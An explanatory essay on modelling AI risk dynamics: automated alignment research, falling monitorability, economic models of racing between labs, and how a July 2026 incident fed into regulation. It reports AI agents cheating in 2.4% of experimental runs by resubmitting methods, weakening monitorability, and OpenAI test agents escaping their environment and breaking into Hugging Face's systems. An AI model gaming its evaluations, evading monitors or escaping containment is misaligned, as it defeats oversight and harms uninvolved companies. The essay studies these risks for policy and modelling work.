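This link lowers the hazard, and the best evidence for it concerns failures that researchers can already measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on ten such failures, including deception, flattery of the user and leaks of private information. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours repeatedly proposing training methods, testing them on a small model and comparing scores. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities didn't count. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test that the agents had never seen.

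For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to come up with a method. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after about six hours of searching on average. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods and the humans could not, and because the agents' score is the highest of roughly 150 noisy ones. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human $150, so the agents would be useful even if their typical idea were worse. The agents also needed monitoring, because they cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

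Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the rest of safety research will gain much less. Capability researchers can train a model, score it and try again, but safety researchers can't give a possibly dangerous system the chance to do serious harm and see what happens. They study indirect signs instead and have to judge what those signs mean. Human judgement on such questions is often wrong in systematic ways, so an AI trained to win human approval will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Copies of one model also share blind spots, so ten reassuring studies may be little stronger evidence than one. Developers could become confident that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research was trying to deceive them.

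The two papers are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly because a benchmark can show whether a fix works, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of automating work on the rest. The remaining disagreement is over how much of the risk comes from failures that a benchmark can detect. Capability research also involves questions that are hard to score, such as which project to pursue, and AI may help less with these than with running experiments. The gap between how much AI helps capability research and how much it helps safety research may therefore be narrower than Bowkis and colleagues imply, though a bad safety judgement could be irreversible, whereas a badly chosen project wastes money.

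How much the dispute matters can be calculated. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats safety knowledge as a stock, S, that reduces the hazard:

hazard = danger × e^(−S)

The danger depends on how capable AI is and how fast it is improving. Gan takes the starting scenario from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027. In that scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Both numbers are the group's judgements.

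In Gan's version, capability research becomes ten times as productive over those 18 months for the same computing power, while safety research adds knowledge at a constant rate. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at any later level of capability by almost two-thirds. But capability takes about 15 months to get halfway and only 3 more to finish. Three-quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in those last 3 months, and the safety research done in that time cuts the hazard by less than a quarter.

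| Rise in the productivity of safety research over the 18 months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None (Gan's assumption) | 75% |
| About threefold | 61% |
| Tenfold, the same as capability research | 41% |

The lower two rows are new calculations from Gan's equations with everything else unchanged. Whether safety research gains as much from AI as capability research does changes the risk by 34 percentage points here, and a static forecast has no term for it. Even with equal gains, the risk remains large, because developers in this scenario put ten times as much computing power into capability research as into safety, and most of the help from AI arrives late. Competition between developers could keep the split in computing power uneven.

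### Safer systems reach more users

Safety work also makes AI systems more usable, which hastens their deployment and offsets part of the benefit. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models firms that rent a language model from a provider. A travel agency's chatbot, for example, might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking and damage the agency's reputation. Safety training makes such accidents rarer, which lowers the cost of using the model, so firms produce more and use the model more.

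Total harm is the amount of use multiplied by the harm per use. If safety training halves accidents per conversation but the number of conversations triples, total accidents rise by 50%. With the same halving, accidents fall only if the number of conversations less than doubles. Tsoy's argument is theoretical and covers everyday errors rather than catastrophes, so it supports the direction of the link but gives little evidence of its size.

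For catastrophic risk, safety research and AI progress are probably linked through decisions about release. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which AI and human researchers assess whether the next generation of AI is safe. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys that generation, which then helps to assess the one after it. Progress in safety research thus brings more capable systems into use sooner. The plan intends this when the assessment is right, but an overconfident assessment could release a system that a more cautious one would have held back. A model should therefore include two arrows from safety research, one that lowers the danger of each system and one that speeds up deployment. A model with only the first will exaggerate what safety research achieves.

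In another loop, wider use of AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and so for more capable systems. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their fullest model but leave it out of their threshold calculation, partly because it is slower than the research loop.

### More capable systems become harder to test and monitor

Growing capability also makes danger harder to notice. Developers increasingly use one AI system to monitor another's actions and written reasoning, so that they can stop harm before it happens. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as how well monitors can catch a particular system. The institute's earlier report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that oversight would probably erode without intervention. The institute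 then tracked the relevant properties in its pre-release tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

Other protections have improved. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. A modeller needs separate variables for this kind of resistance to misuse and for monitorability, which concerns catching the system's own misbehaviour.

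Falling monitorability can make a dangerous trend look like a safe one. Suppose AI systems misbehave seriously 10 times in one year and monitors catch 80% of the cases. The next year they misbehave 20 times and monitors catch 30%. The number of known cases drops from 8 to 6 while the true number doubles. Developers and governments respond to the known cases, so the balancing loop that should limit misbehaviour weakens as misbehaviour increases. Falling monitorability also makes the safety assessments that Bowkis and colleagues describe less reliable, because assessors see less of what the systems do.

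A modeller can represent this by treating the share of misbehaviour that monitors catch as a separate stock, which falls as capability rises. The stock also needs an inflow, because developers can choose to spend effort on keeping their systems easy to monitor. The institute's results show the direction of the recent trend but don't separate the effect of capability from that of developers' training choices, so extending the decline in a straight line would treat those choices as part of a fixed trend.

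## Modelling how developers react to rivals

How much computing power a developer gives to safety research depends partly on what its competitors are doing. A racing response is a decision to go faster or take more risk because a rival does. Two developers who both respond this way form a reinforcing loop in which one speeds up, the other follows, and the first then has a reason to speed up again. Economists published several models of AI races in 2026. In all of them, rivalry can make development more dangerous than any competitor wants, but the models differ on when competitors would hold back.

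### Trading safety for speed

Most of these models cite *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published in a journal in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

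Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But each of the n teams had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. At that point no team can do better by changing its own safety level, a situation that economists call a Nash equilibrium. More teams or more enmity make it less safe. A larger µ makes it safer, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

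The table applies the paper's formulas to µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, adding teams usually raises the risk, and so does letting teams know each other's capabilities. When capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival has to cut corners to stay ahead, while one with a big lead can be careful. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer because the winner is more likely to be a capable team that took few risks. With µ = 10, the risk falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

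Each team in this model chooses only once, so it can't respond to what another team has done. Armstrong and colleagues do suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium gradually, each reducing its safety a little, then a little more as the others do the same. That process is a feedback loop, but the model calculates only the equilibrium.

### Racing for something with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a critical number of firms, the firms still race even though achieving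 AGI has a negative expected value for them.

The reason is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, as Dziuda explains in a summary from the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the firm that builds AGI gains 100 if it goes well, but there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 200. Building it is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so a firm would prefer that nobody did. But if a rival is going ahead, a firm can expect −80 if it stays out and −50 if it joins with an even chance of winning, so it joins. This holds only if its entry adds little to the danger. If a second competitor raised the chance of catastrophe to 55%, joining would be worth −87.5 and the firm would do better to stay out.

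*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method, treating investment as an option a firm can use now or later. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms rush into a losing investment.

The critical number of firms also determines how extra resources affect safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because firms spend part of the increase on safety, but in a crowded market it makes AGI more dangerous. A modeller who assumes that limiting computing power always makes the resulting AI less dangerous is therefore assuming a crowded market.

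### When rivals hold each other back

The Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the most common description of the race between AI developers. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so one side's restraint gives the other no reason to hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this description and argues that racing is against a competitor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

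*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a model of two firms to show that either side could be right, depending on the level of risk. If the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, each firm continues regardless of what the other does. If the risk is high, each firm wants to stop as long as its rival stops too, which makes the race a coordination problem. The paper quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor also paused. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

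In a second model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, so it can slow down and speed up again. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, and both firms face a hazard whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. Full-speed research raises a firm's profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. Pacing means both firms advance only as fast as safety does.

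The calculation is simplest when the hazard is constant as long as capability is ahead of safety. If both firms pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g) × (α − β) and avoids the hazard, so both prefer pacing when the hazard is larger than that loss. But a firm whose rival is racing gives up more by slowing down, (1 − g) × α, because it also loses ground to the rival. Suppose α is 30% a year, β is 20%, and safety advances at half of full speed.

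| Hazard while capability is ahead of safety | What profit-seeking firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Both race |
| 5% to 15% a year | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 15% a year | Both can sustain pacing, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium |

If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the two boundaries would fall to about 2% and 6%. Faster safety research therefore reduces the danger directly and also weakens the racing response, because keeping level with safety then costs a firm less. Rapid profit growth has the opposite effect. If safety again advanced at half speed and profits doubled every year while both firms raced (continuous growth of about 69% a year), the lower boundary would be about 35% a year. The formula assumes that the owners discount future profits faster than those profits grow. These firms care only about profit,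 and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about harm to everyone else.

Pacing also has to start early. In the model, a leader whose systems are already far ahead of safety keeps racing, because those systems would remain dangerous for years during a pause.

### What rivals can see

In the middle range, each firm holds back because it expects its rival to race if it speeds up. This deters a firm only if its rival would find out. A developer can use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and Fudenberg and Koh show that such a lag lets a firm build a lead before its rival can respond. Their equations give the longest lag at which firms will keep pacing. With the numbers above and a 15% discount rate, that lag is about six months if the hazard is 5.5% a year, one year at 6%, and nearly six years at 10%. Secrecy is therefore most damaging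 when firms have only a weak reason to pace. An outside evaluator with access to unreleased models could shorten the lag.

Faster detection can also do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that can't restart once they stop, where each suspects its rival may be irrational and never stop. If this suspicion is strong, both race until disaster strikes. If it is moderate, each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first when detection is faster. This can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, and that equilibrium returns only once detection is fast enough.

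Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information makes a race more dangerous, whereas here it usually makes restraint easier. This is because the teams in their model can't respond to each other, so they can use information only to judge how hard they must compete. A feedback model should therefore have one variable for how well developers know who is ahead and another for how soon they notice that a rival has sped up.

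### Splitting the incentive to race into parts

Gan puts numbers on the reasons why developers race. The model described earlier, in which the most dangerous stretch of AI development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, also has three competing labs. Each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and a lab that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize. A lab accepts a month's delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

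N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake, and κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of winning. With Gan's values, the required reduction is about 8.3 percentage points of hazard for each month.

| Part of the incentive | Size per month | Why it encourages speed |
|---|---|---|
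| Discounting | 0.25 points | Later profits are worth less |
| Shared hazard | 0.5 points | Each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds |
| Contest | 7.5 points | A head start takes the prize from rivals |

If one rule bound all three labs, only the first part would remain. The rule that is best for the labs would extend the 18 months to 69 and lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. It would also cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power, which is close to a pause. A rule that allowed at most a year's delay would lower the chance only to 47%.

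The contest's share of the risk depends on the order in which the motives are removed, although it looks like the dominant motive in the table. Removing only the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Removing only the shared-hazard problem lowers it to 33%, so removing the contest afterwards accounts for just 39% of the total reduction. The two motives multiply each other, because a lab that counts a third of the hazard it adds gives three times as much weight to every private benefit of speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the reduction, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%.

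Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab nearly stops capability research, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Models differ on whether rivals respond to restraint by slowing down or speeding up. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a slight slowdown by slowing down if the prize is large enough and by speeding up if it is smaller. The chosen values lie exactly on the boundary between the two, so a slight slowdown may get no response. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when a firm makes a credible commitment to do so.

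Labs in this model also react to safety measures. If every lab had to raise the share of its computing power that it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would then fall only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited the labs' speed.

### An experiment with people

Theory can't show whether people respond to rivals in these ways. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 online participants as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split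 them. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and a winner who had chosen it half the time had half that chance.

The data supported neither of the two main hypotheses that the researchers had registered in advance. Participants facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and participants' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. (The researchers added the 10% group later.) The rules may explain part of the first result. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win. Making that one choice earns an average of about 99 points at the 90% level and 103 at the 60% level, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout, so the two groups had almost the same incentive to try it.

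In analyses the researchers had not planned, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had done so. For someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, that means choosing it about 65% of the time.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

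A short game like this can show that ordinary people tend to match a rival's risk-taking even when they could lose their winnings, but not how strongly a laboratory would respond. A laboratory has several rivals whose work it sees only in part, and its managers answer to investors, staff and regulators over years. The game also leaves out the shared catastrophe central to the economic models, because each player's risk-taking endangered only their own payoff. Even within the game, the results don't establish cause and effect, because each choice also reflects what happened in earlier rounds.

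### What developers have said and done

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 gives some direct evidence of a racing response. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that promise, arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

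The new policy says when Anthropic will respond to its competitors' behaviour, which makes it unusually useful to a modeller.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
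| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay when a close competitor has weak protections. The first two also depend on good evidence about competitors, so hidden capabilities make them less likely to apply. The policy warns of a careful developer pausing while careless ones go on, but says this had not yet happened. Anthropic was therefore responding to what it expected competitors to do, which a model that includes only observed behaviour would miss. But a company can cite its rivals to justify a decision it wanted to make anyway. Anthropic also gave other reasons, including slow government action and the difficulty of telling whether an AI model has crossed a danger threshold.

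Five months later, on 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories included senior executives and that they wanted these tools in case a slowdown became necessary. Fudenberg and Koh report that Amodei called for pacing in September and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon expressed support.

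These statements suggest that many people at the laboratories see the race as a coordination problem. They are weaker evidence of what the companies would do, because signing is easy and most employees don't decide how fast their company moves. On 29 September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan argues that it won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

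### When competition rewards safety

Rivals can also push each other to be safer. Anthropic (2026) says it published its first policy in 2023 partly to start a "race to the top", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The timing is consistent with this influence, but Anthropic is judging its own effect on rivals, and all three companies were under the same public pressure. The later removal of the pause promise shows that a safety commitment can weaken when a company doubts that others will match it.

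In Tsoy's model, firms that rent a language model have a commercial reason to compete on safety. Safety training lowers the cost of using the language model, so a firm that invests in it can take business from its rivals. Each firm therefore invests more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profits. The desire to take business from rivals also drives the contest in Gan's model, but in Tsoy's model customers reward reliability instead of early arrival. The company that supplies the language model may still invest too little in safety, because the firms that rent it keep part of the benefit.

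How much competition on safety reduces catastrophic risk depends on what customers notice. A business can switch suppliers after a chatbot gives bad legal advice, but it can't easily tell which developer is less likely to lose control of a future system, and after a catastrophe there would be no supplier left to switch to. Competition could still reduce catastrophic risk if the work that prevents ordinary failures also prevents catastrophic ones, or if customers avoid developers that have had alarming accidents.

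### The racing response as an equation

The simplest version has two identical developers, each of which sets its speed by the rule

speed = b + k × (rival's speed when last observed)

where b is the speed it would choose if its rival stood still, and k is the strength of the racing response. If k is 0.3, a developer speeds up by 3 units when its rival speeds up by 10. As long as k is below 1, both developers eventually settle at a speed of b / (1 − k).

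| k | Final speed, as a multiple of b |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |

If k is 1 or above, the two developers keep accelerating until something else stops them, such as a shortage of chips. If k is negative, a developer slows down when its rival speeds up, perhaps because it has given up on winning.

How much of this happens within the forecast period depends partly on how long each developer takes to see and respond to its rival's move. Suppose both start at speed b and take six months to respond. With k at 0.3, they close 70% of the gap to their final speed in the first six months, but with k at 0.9, they need more than three years to close half of it.

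A modeller can add the fear of disaster as a balancing term:

speed = b + k × (rival's speed when last observed) − m × (danger as the developer sees it)

Here m is how strongly perceived danger slows a developer down. Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest that k should vary with the danger, since firms in their model race whatever their rival does when the hazard is low and copy the rival only when it is higher. If customers reward safety, b should be lower for a developer that loses business after accidents.

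Nobody has measured k for AI developers. Gan's results imply a value of about 0.3 when one lab almost stops its capability research, since rivals cut theirs by 15 percentage points in response to its cut of 50. They imply about 0.1 when the lab slows only to 10%. But both values depend on κ, the effect of a head start on the odds of winning, which Gan set so that labs would spend half of their computing power on capability research. Halving κ would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%, and doubling it would raise the chance to 81%. The experiment's 15-point rise in Unsafe choices can't be used as a value for k, because it measures how often people take a risk in a game, not how fast companies work.

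To measure k, a researcher would need to see how rivals respond when a developer changes speed for reasons of its own. Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI paused its model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, as Axios reported. But the escape could have alarmed the other developers too. If they had also slowed down, it would have been hard to tell whether they were following OpenAI (k) or reacting to the danger (m).

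## Modelling how incidents lead to public concern and regulation

OpenAI's pause in July 2026 was one reaction to the escape of its agents. Politicians and prosecutors also reacted, but more slowly. An incident makes later ones less likely through regulation only if somebody discloses it and works out what happened, the public worries about it, politicians propose and pass a law, officials enforce that law, and developers change what they do.

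The delays between these steps add up, and some incidents drop out at each one. If each of the seven steps after an incident succeeds 80% of the time, only 21% of incidents (0.8⁷) change what developers do. A modeller who draws one arrow from "incidents" to "regulation", with a two-year delay, is making assumptions about all seven steps without checking any of them.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

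In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish on their own. It is a good worked example because most of the steps have dates.

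| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the intrusion began |
|---|---|---|
| The models are inside Hugging Face's systems | 11 to 13 July | 0 to 2 |
| Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an unknown AI system | Week of 13 July | 2 to 8 |
| OpenAI announces that the models were its own | 21 July | 10 |
| Two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | 12 |
| OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national rules | 9 September | 60 |
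| Two senators demand information from OpenAI | 10 September | 61 |
| California's attorney general serves a subpoena on OpenAI | 29 September | 80 |
| A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | 30 September | 81 |
| California sues OpenAI | Mid-November | About 127 |

Disclosure was quick but depended on luck. Covino and colleagues think the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds of the AI safety laws in California, Illinois and New York, so what the public learned depended on the two companies' willingness to disclose it. OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July, days after Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion. If the models had entered a company that was worse at spotting intruders, the public might never have learned of the incident. At the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that many such incidents never become public (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing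 Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

The next step, understanding, also needed OpenAI's help. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Hugging Face knew an AI system was responsible but not which model powered it. Covino and colleagues expect attribution to get harder as capable open-weight models spread, because anyone can download and run them.

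Proposals followed within two days. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would let homeland security officials order companies to shut down models that put human life or the economy at risk. Other members of Congress proposed the FRONTIER Act the same day. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) describes it as a national framework of audits, incident reports and risk assessments for the largest developers. Most of this framework must have been drafted before the incident, because two days is too short to write one. A month later, one congressman still hoped to add language about containing models because of the incident, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

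How quickly a law is proposed is a poor guide to whether it fits the problem. A power to order a shutdown is useful once someone knows that a system needs shutting down, and in this case OpenAI didn't know for about nine days. The rules OpenAI requested in September fit the problem better. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they include mandatory monitoring for misaligned behaviour and prompt written notice whenever a model gets round security controls. A modeller should therefore let each law reduce only the part of the hazard it addresses.

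### What had become law

At the federal level, the chain from incidents to regulation had got only as far as proposals. *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported in mid-September that no bill had enough support to advance. President Trump had called the issue a "hoax", and the Senate's majority whip saw no solution close to getting a vote. In mid-November, after the midterm elections, Londono wrote for the libertarian Cato Institute that members of the incoming Congress wanted to regulate AI, but that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). The new Congress does not sit until January 2027.

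On 8 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two of four bills that OpenAI supported. The four cover independent evaluation of AI, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and the protection of children who use chatbots. The incident may have helped the two signed bills pass, but it probably didn't prompt them, because California bills that reach the governor in September have usually been in the legislature since the winter.

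California's existing AI safety law, SB 53, was of little use. Newsom signed it in 2025 after vetoing a stronger bill, SB 1047, and the narrower law didn't cover the July incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). More than a year after SB 53 passed, the state was still deciding how to implement it (Ziosi, 2026, *Trust but Verify*).

California began enforcement anyway, with a formal investigation that the Attorney General's Office dates to August in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office later sued OpenAI, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI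 agent hack* (2026) ties the suit directly to the Hugging Face intrusion. A nonprofit group had already sued in September under the state's computer-access law, and OpenAI called that suit "completely without merit". These lawsuits are only the start of enforcement, and courts may take years to decide whether either will change anything.

The July case didn't follow the steps in order. Prosecutors acted without waiting for a new law, and OpenAI changed its behaviour before prosecutors acted. It paused training and said it was strengthening its security and alignment practices, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The executive branch can also act faster than Congress, as it did in June when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. A feedback-loop model needs to include these shortcuts, each with its own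 delay, or it will underestimate how quickly society responds. It should also allow for some shortcuts to fade, because a company that tightens its procedures voluntarily can loosen them once attention moves on.

California offers a rough estimate of the delay when regulation takes the slow route through a legislature. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 started much of the recent political interest in AI, and Newsom signed SB 53 34 months later, in September 2025. Getting the law to work takes longer still. On 3 September 2026, five legislators behind the California, Illinois and New York laws said in *A JOINT STATEMENT OF STATE LEGISLATIVE SPONSORS OF FRONTIER AI SAFETY LAWS* that AI will probably advance faster than governments can act. They asked the laboratories to agree on a safe pace among themselves and have outsiders check that they keep to it, though they did not mean this to replace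 legislation.

### Did the public become more worried?

Companies and officials took all the actions in the table above, but public alarm may not have pushed them to act. Two members of Congress introduced the Kill Switch Act only two days after OpenAI's announcement, before any pollster could have measured a change in public opinion. Legislators also read the news, and they may act because they are worried themselves or expect voters to be worried later. A model in which incidents affect politicians only through public opinion would get this case wrong.

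To tell whether the incident changed public opinion, researchers need answers to the same question from similar people before and after July. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey provides a usable baseline because it closed a month before the intrusion. It asked members of the public how likely a deadly or very costly AI-driven event was. If the institute asked again, higher estimates would be some evidence that opinion had changed.

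It would still be weak evidence about this one incident. Other news arrived in the same weeks, including the Pacing the Frontier statement in July and, in September, the public resignation of an Anthropic researcher who said AI companies cared more about beating each other than safety. An election campaign was also under way. Monthly polls would help, since a jump in concern in late July that then held steady would point to the incident, while a gradual rise from spring to autumn would not.

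Polls also need to measure how much people care. Someone can believe that AI is dangerous and still vote on prices or immigration, in which case a legislator loses no vote by ignoring that belief. The share of people who name AI as the country's most important problem is a better guide to political pressure than the share who say they are worried.

Until someone has measured the effect, a modeller should try a wide range of values for it, including zero. The simplest model treats concern as a stock that rises with incidents and falls as people forget. If concern halves every year, only 14% remains after the 34 months that California took. A law that takes that long needs something else to sustain support for it, such as further incidents, campaigners, or committed legislators.

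### Four views of warning shots

People who expect warning shots to help argue that AI risk is too abstract for most politicians until something happens. An incident makes the risk concrete and lets everyone see that everyone else has noticed it, so nobody has to be the first to raise a strange-sounding worry. The political scientist John Kingdon called such moments policy windows, and argued that they open when people recognise a problem, a workable solution is ready and the politics are favourable.

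July 2026 fits the first two conditions. Covino and colleagues call the incident a "clear warning shot", and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, used the same phrase about recent incidents in Senate testimony. Congress had several bills to choose from, but the president was opposed. Kingdon's account implies that a modeller should multiply the three conditions rather than average them. Suppose recognition of the problem scores 0.9 out of 1, readiness of a solution 0.8, and the politics 0.1. Averaging gives 0.6, which would make a law look likely, while multiplying gives 0.07, which is closer to what happened.

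A second group thinks warning shots work only if people have prepared for them. One campaigner asks readers to imagine that an AI system running intensive-care machines decides to let several thousand patients die. The news would arrive one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut, another a bad software update, and relatives of a prominent victim might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the true cause, most people would have settled on an explanation or lost interest. On this view, an incident's effect is roughly proportional to the number of people who already understood what it would mean and had a response ready.

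The FRONTIER Act, which was nearly finished when the models escaped, is good evidence for this view. But preparation is hard to measure in advance. If an incident doesn't lead to regulation, people can always say afterwards that there was too little preparation, so the view could end up explaining every outcome. A modeller who adopts it should decide beforehand how to measure preparation, for example by counting drafted bills with sponsors from both parties.

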